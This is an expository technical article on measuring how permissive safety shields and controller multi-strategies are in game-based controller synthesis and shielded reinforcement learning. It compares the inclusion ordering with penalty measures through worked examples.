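# Measuring the permissiveness of shields and controller strategies

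## Games, decision processes, shields and strategies that allow several actions

Permissiveness is the amount of freedom that a controller or safety mechanism leaves to whatever acts under it. The notion comes from controller synthesis, a branch of computer science in which an algorithm computes a controller that meets a formal requirement in a given model of a system. The controller can prescribe exactly one action in each situation or allow a set of acceptable actions. A shield is a component that restricts or replaces an agent's actions at runtime so that a formal specification holds in an assumed model of the agent's environment. Like a controller, it can leave the agent one action or several.

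Two equally safe shields can differ greatly in how much they allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The paper's shield opens the valve when the water gets very low, and it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an open valve can add 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing flows out. A cruder shield that kept the level between 40 and 60 litres would be just as safe, but if heating used the least energy at 80 litres, a learning agent restricted by that shield would never discover it. The cruder shield is clearly worse, but saying how much worse requires a measure. Researchers have proposed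 several, which can rank the same pair of strategies differently.

### Games and decision processes

A two-player game on a graph has a finite set of states, each owned by either the controller or the environment. The owner of the current state picks one of that state's outgoing edges, the game moves along it, and this repeats forever. The resulting infinite sequence of states is a play, or run. The environment represents everything the controller cannot control and is treated as an opponent, so a controller is correct only if it meets its requirement against every possible sequence of environment moves.

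*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone crossing a grid of cells in a southwest wind. Cell 4A has free air to the north, in 4B, and a building to the east, in 5A and 5B. If the controller picks north, the environment determines whether the drone arrives in 4B or drifts into 5B and crashes. If the controller picks east, the drone hits the building whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can meet its requirement whatever the environment does, so 4A is outside it even though the drone has not yet crashed.

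A Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the opponent with chance. It consists of states, an initial state, a set of available actions in each state and, for every state s and available action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state. In the MDP version of the drone example, flying north from 4A leads to 4B with probability p and into the building with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.99, flying north is a modest risk in the MDP, although it is a losing move in the game. The choice of model therefore partly determines how much freedom a shield can allow.

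A stochastic game has both an opponent and chance. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) model a robot that moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. When the controller sends the first robot east, the environment decides whether the second robot impedes it, and if so, chance determines whether the first robot gets through. The model would be an MDP without the environment's choices, and an ordinary two-player game without chance.

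### Objectives

An objective is the set of runs that count as success. The literature on permissiveness mostly uses these:

- Safety: the run never leaves a given set of states. The drone never hits a building.
- Reachability: the run visits a target set at least once.
- Büchi: the run visits a given set infinitely often, as when a drone must keep coming back to its charger. The co-Büchi objective asks that from some point on the run stays inside a given set.
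- Parity: every state carries a whole number, its priority, and the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often must be even.
- A probability bound: in an MDP or stochastic game, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some threshold ν.

*Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) defines safety and reachability as duals, since a run fails to reach a target exactly when it always stays outside it. Safety objectives differ from other objectives in that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. For a drone, "reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because failure is certain once 30 minutes have passed without the drone reaching the target. "Reach the target eventually" is a liveness property, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never reach it.

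Parity objectives are useful because they are general. As *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) explains, they can express all ω-regular objectives, roughly the requirements that a finite automaton can check on an infinite run, and hence nearly everything that people specify in verification. Büchi is the special case with priority 0 on the set to revisit and priority 1 everywhere else. Conventions differ between papers. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use the smallest recurring priority, while Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, use the largest. Renumbering the priorities turns one convention into the other.

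*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines safety by the probability bound. This coincides with ordinary safety when ν = 0, but when ν is above zero, risk accumulates along a run. Suppose each use of a shortcut leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. One use meets a bound of 0.1, but two uses carry a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so judging the second use requires knowing about the first.

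### Strategies, multi-strategies and soundness

A strategy determines the controller's next action. In general, it may depend on the whole history (the run so far). A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and a finite-memory strategy keeps a bounded summary of the past. The MDP literature usually uses the term "policy" instead, and often allows a policy to randomise by returning a probability distribution over actions.

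*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses a two-state game to show why memory matters. In the first state the controller can stay or move on, and the objective is to move on eventually. Of the two memoryless strategies, "always move" wins and "always stay" loses. "Stay once, then move" also wins, but it needs one bit of memory.

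A multi-strategy gives a set of allowed actions instead of a single action. It maps each history that ends in a controller state to a non-empty subset of the actions available there. A memoryless multi-strategy assigns one such subset to each state. *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games* (Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, 2009) uses the name and assigns penalties to blocked moves. Earlier, *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz) treated these objects as nondeterministic strategies and ordered them by the behaviours they allow.

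An ordinary strategy complies with a multi-strategy if it only ever picks allowed actions. A multi-strategy is thus shorthand for a set of strategies, as Goeminne and Monmege describe it in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*. When the multi-strategy is itself random, compliance also depends on how likely it is to allow each set of actions. Dräger and colleagues give an example that, in one state, allows {east, south} with probability 0.5, only {south} with probability 0.3 and only {east} with probability 0.2. A compliant strategy must go south when only south is allowed, and it may choose between east and south with any probabilities when both are allowed. Its overall probability of going south therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A strategy that goes east with probability 0.8 does not comply, since the maximum for east is 0.7.

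A multi-strategy is sound for an objective if every compliant strategy achieves the objective, whatever the environment does. In the robot example, the robot must reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. A multi-strategy that allows both directions at the start, and then only the matching second leg, is sound because even the slower route meets the requirement.

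Soundness depends on all the permissions together, so it can fail even when each permission looks harmless. In the two-state game of Wen and colleagues, staying once more is harmless by itself, but the memoryless multi-strategy that always allows both "stay" and "move" is unsound because one of its compliant strategies stays forever. A multi-strategy that allows both on the first step and only "move" afterwards is sound.

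### Reinforcement learning and shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment that researchers usually model as an MDP with unknown probabilities. At each step t, it observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward rₜ. It aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To find such a policy, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of those actions may be dangerous.

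A shield can enter this loop before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a set of actions to choose from. A post-shield lets an acceptable action through and replaces a forbidden one. Alshiekh and colleagues, who call the two versions preemptive and post-posed, build both from a two-player safety game (602 states for the water tank). The game combines the safety specification with an abstraction, a coarse finite model of how the environment can behave. They then compute the game's winning region. In general this takes a backward search, which starts from the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set collected so far, until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region. The pre-shield allows exactly the actions that keep the play inside this region. The post-shield runs the same test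 on the action the agent proposes and, if the action fails, substitutes a fixed one that passes. If the agent supplies a ranked list, the post-shield takes the highest-ranked action that passes.

Pre-shields fit easily into current software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of every state-action pair from an MDP or stochastic game. At every training step, the tool gives the learner a Boolean mask that marks each action as allowed or blocked. In the paper's slippery-cliff environment, where the agent has to avoid lava, the risk threshold determines how far from the lava the agent must stay.

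Heck and colleagues show how to convert pre-shields and post-shields into each other, so the difference between them matters less for measuring permissiveness than it might seem. The pre-shield corresponding to a post-shield allows exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield requires a rule for replacing forbidden choices, and theirs redirects the agent to the safest available actions. Two post-shields can therefore allow the same policies but replace forbidden choices with different actions. This may matter a lot to a learner, but a measure based only on what a shield allows won't capture it. Heck and colleagues also note that the permissive controllers in the synthesis literature amount to pre-shields with extra constraints, so a sound multi-strategy can serve directly as a shield.

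Papers do not use the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" entirely consistently. Anand and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one applied to a finished policy.

### Guarantees relative to a model

All of these guarantees hold in the model, but they hold in the real world only as far as the model fits it. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, but it cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct includes this limit, because any behaviour that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the controller. The shield therefore stops blocking if the real tank ever does something the abstraction excludes.

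Claims about permissiveness depend on the model in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. This means that for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and the agent's observations, in which that action could lead to a violation that nothing later can rule out. The actual environment may be different. In the tank example, the shield sometimes forbids closing the valve because the level might fall too far before the valve can open again, even though the level might also stay where it is. A vaguer abstraction gives the environment player more moves, so the resulting shield blocks at least as much, and the proof of minimal interference still holds.

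### Why allow more than one action

A controller that prescribes a single action has no alternative when an actuator jams. Bernet and colleagues point out that a more permissive controller may be able to do something else instead of waiting for the fault to clear. In their 2011 paper, Bouyer and colleagues include timing errors among the faults that permissiveness can help with. For handling faults, a second allowed action in a state is far more useful than a sixth, and it is most useful in the states where faults occur.

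An engineer may also want to add a constraint to a controller that already works, or to solve several specifications separately and then combine the results. The natural way to combine multi-strategies is to intersect their allowed sets, since a run that complies with both strategies has both guarantees. This works only if the intersection is never empty. Two single-action strategies will usually disagree somewhere, leaving no allowed action there, but larger sets are more likely to overlap.

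The remaining motive is the one behind shielded learning. Wen and colleagues first extract a permissive strategy that guarantees the specification, then let a learner that doesn't know the reward function in advance look for the highest reward within that strategy. In their two-state game, each step in the first state gives a reward of 10 and the second state gives none. Suppose there is no way back to the first state and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving to the second state at once gives a return of 10, and staying for five extra steps first gives about 47. The return approaches 100 as the stay gets longer, but staying forever violates the objective. A sound multi-strategy that allows at most five extra steps therefore limits the learner's return to about 47.

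The effect also appears in trained agents. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. Each shield allowed an action if, once the drone had taken it, the lowest achievable probability of a crash within 20 steps was at most the shield's threshold of 0.00, 0.03 or 0.05. With either of the looser thresholds, the drone learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly larger distance from the walls. With the zero threshold, it took a longer route around them and earned a lower final reward. This comparison does not isolate permissiveness, because the looser shields allowed more actions by accepting some risk, whereas the two water-tank shields differ only in permissiveness.

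## Comparing strategies by the behaviours they allow

The oldest way to compare two multi-strategies is to order them by the plays they allow, without assigning numbers. One is at least as permissive as the other if it allows every play the other allows. In the water-tank example, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every run that the 40-to-60-litre shield allows, and many more, so it is more permissive. The comparison needs no weights, probabilities or rewards.

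### Origins in supervisory control

The idea comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the early 1980s. The theory deals with systems whose behaviour is a sequence of discrete events, such as a factory where parts arrive and machines start or break down. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events. For example, it can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down.

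Permissiveness entered supervisory control theory to rule out trivial solutions. As Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recount in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a supervisor that disables every controllable event often meets the specification, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that leaves the system's behaviour as rich as the specification permits. One reviewer objected that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper was not accepted until it reached a third journal.

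In that paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem to finding the largest controllable language inside a legal one. A language here is a set of event sequences, and the legal language contains the sequences that satisfy the specification. Let L be the set of sequences that the system can produce without a supervisor, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and pre(K) the set of all prefixes of sequences in K. The language K is controllable if

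pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K).

A language is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence is also permitted. The union of two controllable languages is controllable, because every sequence in the union comes from one of the two languages, which already contains that sequence's uncontrollable continuations. The same holds for any number of languages, so the union of all controllable languages inside the legal one is the single largest solution.

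Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway lets through only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can close any door except one. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the largest solution, either animal may leave its room first, and the supervisor then shuts the other in. The cat may roam the rest of the maze, but the mouse may enter only the rooms from which it can return.

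### The largest multi-strategy in a safety game

Bernet and colleagues applied the order to games in 2002. For a multi-strategy σ and a state v, they define Beh(v, σ) as the set of all plays, finite or infinite, that start in v and comply with σ. They make this set empty if σ does not guarantee a win from v, so a multi-strategy cannot rank higher in the order by allowing losing plays. σ subsumes σ′ if Beh(v, σ′) ⊆ Beh(v, σ) for every state v. Papers in this line of work usually call a sound multi-strategy a "winning strategy".

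In a safety game, the winning multi-strategy that allows every controller move that stays inside the winning region subsumes all the others. A backward search finds this region by starting with the set W of all states that are not bad and removing states one at a time. It removes a controller state when all its moves lead outside W, and an environment state when at least one of its moves does.

Here is a game with six states, of which X is bad:

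| State | Who moves | Possible moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | controller | B, D | stays in W; both moves allowed |
| B | controller | A, E | stays in W; only A allowed |
| C | controller | X | removed first |
| D | environment | A, B | stays in W |
| E | environment | A, C | removed second |
| X | nobody | X | bad from the start |

C is removed first because its only move leads to X. E is removed next because the environment can move from E to C. No other states are removed, so W consists of A, B and D. The multi-strategy blocks only one move from a state in W, the move from B to E. It blocks this move even though X is two moves away from E and the environment might move from E to A instead.

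No winning multi-strategy can allow that move, however much memory it uses. If it did, the environment could move to C, and the controller would have to enter X. Similarly, the environment can force a bad state from any removed state in any safety game, so no winning multi-strategy can allow a play to enter one. Every play of a winning multi-strategy therefore stays in W, and the largest multi-strategy also allows that play. Conversely, a play that stays in W never reaches a bad state.

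Memory doesn't help here because the danger of E depends only on what can happen from E onwards. A controller that visits D at most three times and then alternates between A and B needs memory, but the memoryless multi-strategy in the table already allows all its plays.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives a running time for the computation that is linear in the number of edges. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the equivalent bound for games with explicit actions, which is linear in the number of states times the number of actions.

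### Classical shields and minimum interference

The pre-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is this multi-strategy for the game that combines the specification with the abstraction. It is sound and meets their requirement of minimum interference because it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety in some environment that fits the abstraction.

The proof constructs such an environment, an MDP that chooses uniformly at random among all the developments the abstraction permits. Every finite sequence of events consistent with the abstraction therefore has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player in the game can force a violation once the action is taken, and a violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps. If the shield allowed such an action, the random environment would have a positive probability of making the moves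 that lead to a violation, whatever the learner did next.

Minimum interference in this sense concerns which actions a shield blocks, not how often it intervenes. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe their shield as restricting the agent "as rarely as possible", but the most permissive shield may intervene more often than a stricter one. Suppose the left branch of a fork in the road runs along a cliff for a hundred steps, and the agent chooses that branch and steers towards the edge at every step. The most permissive shield allows the left turn and then corrects the agent a hundred times, whereas a stricter shield that blocks the left turn intervenes once.

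Inclusion has nevertheless remained the standard test. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) establishes maximal permissiveness by showing that a strategy subsumes every winning strategy. Heck and colleagues express the same property in terms of agents, stating that a classical shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the specification. They also prove that no safe shield can have this property once the specification allows some probability of harm.

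### Why other objectives have no largest multi-strategy

Even without probabilities, a largest winning multi-strategy is no longer guaranteed to exist once the objective goes beyond safety. An example from Bernet and colleagues has three states, L, M and R, all belonging to the controller. From L the controller can go to M or R, from M only to R, and from R to L or R. M has priority 1 and the others have priority 2, so the controller wins exactly when it visits M only finitely often.

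The only cycle through M runs from L to M to R and back to L. A memoryless multi-strategy can break it by forbidding either the move from L to M or the move from R to L. Forbidding L to M still allows the play L, R, L, R, …, and forbidding R to L still allows L, M, R, R, …, so neither multi-strategy subsumes the other. Merging them state by state would allow the whole cycle, and the controller could repeat it forever.

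A multi-strategy with memory can allow more than either. For example, it can permit the move from R to L as long as the play has passed through M fewer than five times. But a multi-strategy with a limit of six subsumes the one with a limit of five, and so on without end. Removing the limit loses the game, so there is no largest winning multi-strategy.

Bernet and colleagues prove that no largest winning multi-strategy exists in any parity game that is not in effect a safety game. Suppose that some infinite path P stays inside the winning region but loses. For any winning multi-strategy σ and any finite prefix u of P, a multi-strategy that follows u for as long as the play does and then switches to σ also wins, because a parity objective depends only on what happens infinitely often and σ takes over from a winning state. A largest winning multi-strategy would therefore have to allow every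 finite prefix of P. But a multi-strategy can only permit or forbid the next move after a finite history, so it would also allow P itself and would not be winning.

A largest winning multi-strategy can therefore exist only if every infinite path inside the winning region wins. In that case the controller only has to stay in the region, which is a safety objective.

Ramadge and Wonham had already encountered part of this obstacle in 1989, when they extended their theory to infinite event sequences. They found that finite unions of controllable behaviours are still controllable, but countably infinite unions need not be. In the L, M, R game, combining finitely many of the limited multi-strategies gives the one with the highest limit, which wins, but combining all of them removes the limit. Ramadge and Wonham also showed that a largest solution still exists if the specification is topologically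 closed relative to the system's behaviour. Roughly, this means that every violation shows up after finitely many events, as with safety.

Supervisory control avoids the problem by using a weaker requirement, usually that the system can always still finish its task. In the cat and mouse example, this means that both animals can always still get home. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) turns this requirement into a variant of a Büchi game and shows that it has a maximally permissive solution, although ordinary Büchi games do not. In the two-state game of Wen and colleagues, always allowing both "stay" and "move" would satisfy the requirement, because "move" remains available forever. The theorem of Bernet and colleagues does not apply, since the requirement concerns which continuations remain possible rather than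 the single play that occurs. However, the controller may never move. Schmuck and colleagues accept this because they assume that the plant will eventually finish if it can.

### Covering every memoryless strategy

For objectives that require progress, Bernet and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They call a winning multi-strategy permissive if it subsumes every memoryless winning one. This definition is natural for parity games, because a controller that can win such a game can win it without memory. They prove that a permissive multi-strategy always exists and needs only finite memory.

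The memory is a row of counters, one for each odd priority. If the game has nₚ states of odd priority p, the counter for p runs from 0 to nₚ. The counters change as follows:

- A visit to a state of even priority p resets the counters for all odd priorities above p.
- A visit to a state of odd priority p adds one to the counter for p and resets the counters above it.
- If the counter for p is already full, the extra one carries over to the next smaller odd priority, as on a car's odometer. If there is no smaller one with room, the memory overflows.

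Pairing every state of the game with every combination of counter values gives a larger game in which the controller only has to keep the counters from overflowing. This is a safety game, so the removal algorithm finds its largest multi-strategy. That multi-strategy works as a multi-strategy with memory in the original game.

The largest multi-strategy in the safety game wins because every losing play overflows the memory. In a losing play, the smallest priority that keeps recurring is some odd p. From some point on, no smaller priority appears to reset p's counter, so the counter fills up and the memory overflows. The largest multi-strategy also subsumes every memoryless winning multi-strategy. If a play under a memoryless winning multi-strategy visited states of odd priority p more than nₚ times with no smaller priority in between, it would visit one of those states twice. Without memory,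 the play could then repeat that loop forever and lose. Plays of memoryless winning multi-strategies therefore never overflow, and the largest multi-strategy in the safety game allows them all.

The L, M, R game has one counter, which runs from 0 to 1, so the safety game has six positions apart from overflow. The first visit to M takes the counter to 1. Nothing resets it, so a second visit would cause an overflow. The resulting multi-strategy allows every move until the play has visited M once, and then blocks only the move from L to M. It subsumes both memoryless multi-strategies, but it is not the largest, because raising the counter's ceiling to 5 would allow more plays.

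The algorithm does not have to build the safety game, which can be exponentially larger than the original game. If the controller can win from a state with some counter reading, it can also win from there with any lower reading, so the algorithm only needs to store the highest winning reading for each state. In the example, this value is 0 for M and 1 for L and R. The multi-strategy allows a move if the new reading does not exceed the value at the destination. The algorithm starts with the highest possible value for every state and lowers the values until they are consistent.

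For n states and d different priorities, this takes O(n^(d/2+1)) time and O(nd log n) space. With 100 states, and ignoring constants, that is about a million steps for four priorities and 10¹² for ten. In 2002 the time bound matched the best one known for the simpler problem of deciding who wins from each state. The procedure is in fact Marcin Jurdziński's existing algorithm for that problem, which was already computing permissive multi-strategies. Researchers have since found faster, quasi-polynomial algorithms for solving parity games, some of which *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) cites.

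*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) points out that the construction subsumes more strategies than required. It includes every strategy, with or without memory, that visits each odd priority p at most nₚ times without visiting a smaller priority in between. The paper extends this idea to Muller games, in which the set of states visited infinitely often determines the winner. Bernet and colleagues mention another extension, to multi-strategies that subsume everything achievable with a given amount of memory. Both extensions require someone to choose a limit on what the strategy allows. Strategy templates, a more recent approach, avoid counters by placing conditions directly on the edges of the game.

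### What inclusion cannot measure

Most pairs of multi-strategies cannot be ranked by inclusion. Suppose one water-tank shield keeps the level between 40 and 60 litres and another keeps it between 50 and 90. The second allows a range twice as wide, but only the first allows the level to stay at 45, so neither is more permissive than the other.

The chance that one of two randomly chosen multi-strategies subsumes the other falls quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose a game has ten controller states, each with three safe moves, and two memoryless multi-strategies are chosen at random, with every non-empty set of moves in each state equally likely. In a single state, the first strategy's set of moves lies inside the second's in 19 of the 49 possible combinations, so the probability that this happens in all ten states is (19/49)¹⁰. Counting both directions, one multi-strategy subsumes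 the other in about 1 case in 6,500.

This matters most when there is no largest multi-strategy. Suppose event b is harmful after event a, and the supervisor cannot see whether a has happened. At the start it can permit a or b, but not both, and inclusion gives no reason to prefer either. Wonham and colleagues describe this as the general situation under partial observation. A solution that no other solution subsumes may exist, but they consider it of little help to a designer, who usually has no idea where it lies among the possible solutions.

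When inclusion ranks two multi-strategies, it does not measure how far apart they are. In the L, M, R game, a limit of six passes and a limit of a million both rank above a limit of five. Ranking first also does not guarantee much freedom. As Heck and colleagues observe, a classical shield may block most actions in a model where nearly everything carries a tiny risk, and still be maximally permissive.

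Counting the allowed plays would not fix this, because plays also contain the environment's choices. In the six-state game, consider two controllers that never have a choice. Both go from B to A, but one goes from A to B and the other from A to D. Starting from A, the first allows exactly one infinite play, while the second allows infinitely many because the environment chooses between A and B at every visit to D. Yet each controller blocks one move in A and one in B, so a measure based on the number of blocked moves, like the one Bouyer and colleagues adopted in 2011, can rate them as equally restrictive.

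## Penalties for blocked moves in reachability games

Comparing multi-strategies by inclusion leaves most pairs unranked, but giving each multi-strategy a number lets us rank every pair. In 2009, Bouyer and colleagues proposed such a number for reachability games, where the controller must bring the play to a goal state, and the play ends there. The designer gives every edge a non-negative integer weight. Each time the play visits a controller state, the multi-strategy incurs a penalty equal to the total weight of the edges it blocks there, whether or not a controller would want to use them.

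For a play v₀, v₁, v₂, …, let Bᵢ be the total weight of the edges that the multi-strategy blocks at vᵢ. Environment states have Bᵢ = 0, because the controller cannot block anything there. The penalty of the play is

B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + …

and the penalty of the multi-strategy is the highest penalty of any play it allows from the starting state. A lower penalty means a more permissive multi-strategy. Only winning multi-strategies take part in the comparison, since one that blocks nothing has penalty 0 even if it lets the play miss the goal.

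In the two-state game of Wen and colleagues, the controller can stay or move on and must eventually move on. Suppose both edges have weight 1. A multi-strategy that allows both moves for n steps and then blocks "stay" has penalty 1, whatever n is. No winning multi-strategy has a lower penalty, because each must block "stay" at some point. A lowest penalty therefore exists, even though increasing n always gives a larger multi-strategy under inclusion.

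The drawback is that every multi-strategy in the chain has penalty 1, including the strategy "always move". With the rewards used earlier for this game, a learner can therefore get very different returns under two multi-strategies with the same penalty.

### A worked example

The main example in the 2009 paper has four states, a, b, c and d, besides the goal and a losing state:

- From a, the play can go to b, c or d. Blocking the edge to b costs 5, and blocking the edge to c costs 1.
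- From b, it can go to the goal or the losing state. Blocking the losing edge costs 6.
- From c, it returns to a.
- From d, it can go to the goal or to b. Blocking the edge to b costs 2.

From b, the controller has to block the losing edge, so the penalty is 6. From d, it can block the edge to b for a penalty of 2 and go straight to the goal, or leave that edge open and incur the penalty of 6 at b. Blocking gives the lower penalty but removes one of the two allowed plays, so the multi-strategy that leaves the edge open ranks higher under inclusion.

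From a, the controller can limit the worst-case penalty to 7 by blocking only the edge to c. The worst play then goes through b, for a penalty of 1 + 6 = 7. Forcing play through d gives a higher penalty of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, because the controller must block the edges from a to b and c, and then the edge from d to b. Allowing only b cannot give a penalty below 7, because it incurs the same 1 and 6.

Blocking an edge early lowers the total penalty when it prevents a larger penalty later. At d, blocking the edge to b adds a penalty of 2 but lowers the later penalty from 6 to 0. At a, blocking the edge to b adds a penalty of 5 and lowers the later penalty only from 6 to 2, so the total rises from 6 to 7.

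The score depends only on the worst play, so freedom on other plays does not affect it. If the multi-strategy allows the edge from a to b, its penalty from a is 7 whether or not it blocks the edge from d to b. It can also allow the edge to c for any finite number of rounds, because the loop through c adds no penalty, but it must eventually block that edge.

### What the total counts

This measure can rank shields very differently from inclusion. In the earlier fork example, the left branch runs along a cliff for a hundred steps. If the controller has to block one move of weight 1 at each of those steps, allowing the left turn leads to a total penalty of 100, while blocking it leads to a penalty of 1 if the other branch is harmless. The stricter shield is then far more permissive by this measure than the one that allows every safe move.

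That ranking is sensible if the designer wants few places where the shield may have to intervene, but wrong for a learner whose highest reward lies along the cliff. The designer would have to give the left turn a weight above 100 to keep the left branch open.

The total penalty also depends only on the moves a multi-strategy blocks, not on those it leaves. Suppose every move has weight 1. A state with six moves, three of them blocked, adds 3 to the penalty but still offers three choices, while a state with only one move adds nothing and offers no choice. Blocking a state's only backup action adds the same penalty as blocking one of five. The total changes with how finely the engineer models the actions, too. Splitting one unsafe move into ten throttle settings makes the penalty for blocking it ten times as large.

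Some penalties are unavoidable on a given route, like the 6 at b. Bouyer and colleagues use such penalties to represent ordinary edge weights, which add up as edges are crossed. To represent an edge of weight 3, they insert a state with one edge leading onward and another, with a penalty of 3 for blocking it, leading to the losing state. Every winning multi-strategy must block the losing edge, so the penalty of a play equals the total weight of its route. A high penalty can therefore come from the weights along the route, in which case it doesn't measure how strict the controller is.

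### Computing the lowest penalty

Bouyer and colleagues also translate penalties into costs in a new game. For every controller state v and every set F of its outgoing edges, they add an environment state (v, F). Moving from v to (v, F) costs the total weight of the edges outside F, and the environment then chooses any edge in F to follow at no cost. An ordinary strategy in the new game picks one set of edges at a time, so it corresponds to a multi-strategy in the original game, and its worst-case cost equals the multi-strategy's penalty.

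Earlier work had shown that ordinary weighted reachability games have memoryless optimal strategies, so this translation implies that a memoryless multi-strategy with the lowest possible penalty also exists. The translation is impractical for computing one in large games, because a state with 20 outgoing edges gives rise to more than a million new states.

The algorithm in the 2009 paper works on the original game. Under a memoryless winning multi-strategy, no play visits a state twice, because it could then repeat the same loop forever and never reach the goal. Every play under an optimal memoryless multi-strategy therefore reaches the goal within n steps, where n is the number of states. So the algorithm only has to compute cⱼ(v), the lowest penalty with which the controller can win from v within j steps, for j up to n.

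At the start, c₀ is 0 for the goal and infinite for every other state. The goal keeps the value 0 throughout. In an environment state, the next value is the highest current value among the successors. In a controller state v, it is

cⱼ₊₁(v) = min over non-empty sets S of successors of [ Σ w(v, u) for u outside S + max cⱼ(u) for u in S ],

where w(v, u) is the weight of the edge from v to u. The first term is the penalty for blocking, and the second is the worst that can follow from the allowed moves.

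Sorting the successors by their current values makes it possible to find the minimum without searching through all the sets. Suppose a set S allows some successor u but blocks another successor u′ whose value is no higher. Adding u′ to S leaves the maximum unchanged, because u has at least as high a value, and removes w(v, u′) from the sum. The larger set is therefore at least as good. Repeating this step shows that some best set consists of the first q successors in the sorted list, for some q. A state with 20 edges then needs 20 comparisons instead of about a million.

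In the example, the values after one step are 2 for d, 6 for b and infinity for c, which cannot reach the goal that quickly. The algorithm has three sets to compare at a:

| Allowed from a | Penalty for blocking | Worst value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5 + 1 | 2 | 8 |
| d, b | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| d, b, c | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The multi-strategy this computation produces may need memory, because the best set of moves to allow can depend on how many steps remain. With four steps available, c has the value 7, since the play can return to a and win from there. Allowing all three moves at a then also gives 7. A controller that allows all three has to count the steps, or the play could cycle between a and c forever.

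To remove the memory, Bouyer and colleagues arrange all the allowed plays in a tree and compare the occurrences of each state. They start with the occurrence that has the lowest remaining penalty, breaking ties by choosing the one from which the play is certain to finish soonest. They copy the behaviour from there to every other occurrence of the same state, then repeat this for the next state. Copying never raises the worst penalty, because past penalties do not change what a play can achieve from its current state. The tie-breaking rule ensures that every play still ends. In the example, the remaining penalty at a is 7 both before and after a detour through c, so the rule selects the later occurrence, where the multi-strategy blocks c. The procedure takes polynomial time.

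### Discounted and mean penalties

Adding up penalties works well for plays that end. In the six-state safety game from the previous section, the environment can return the play to B infinitely often, and each visit adds the weight of the blocked edge from B to E to the total penalty. If that weight is positive, every winning multi-strategy has an infinite total penalty, so the total cannot be used to compare them.

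A discounted penalty stays finite. It also gives more weight to early restrictions, which was the reason Bouyer and colleagues had for considering it. For a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, the discounted penalty of a play is

B₀ + λB₁ + λ²B₂ + …

The mean penalty of a play that ends at vₙ is

(B₀ + B₁ + … + Bₙ) / (n + 1).

For an infinite play, it is the limit superior of these averages, roughly the highest level they keep returning to. In both cases, the worst play again determines the multi-strategy's score.

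With either formula, a controller that must reach a goal can lower its penalty by blocking later. In the two-state game, with weight 1 on both edges, a multi-strategy that allows both moves for n steps and then blocks "stay" has a discounted penalty of λⁿ and a mean penalty of 1/(n + 2). With λ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is about 0.35 for ten steps and 0.005 for fifty. Both penalties approach 0 as n grows, but a penalty of exactly 0 would require never blocking "stay", and the play might then never reach the goal. No multi-strategy is therefore optimal. Both penalties rank these multi-strategies in the same order as inclusion does, and there is no best one under inclusion either.

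Even when an optimal multi-strategy exists, it may need memory. In another example from the 2009 paper, every winning multi-strategy has a discounted penalty of at least 2λ because it must block a losing edge. The only memoryless winning multi-strategy also blocks a loop from the beginning, which raises its penalty to 3λ. If the controller waits n steps before blocking the loop, that block contributes 3λⁿ, which does not affect the worst case once it is at most 2λ. With λ = 0.9, five steps are enough.

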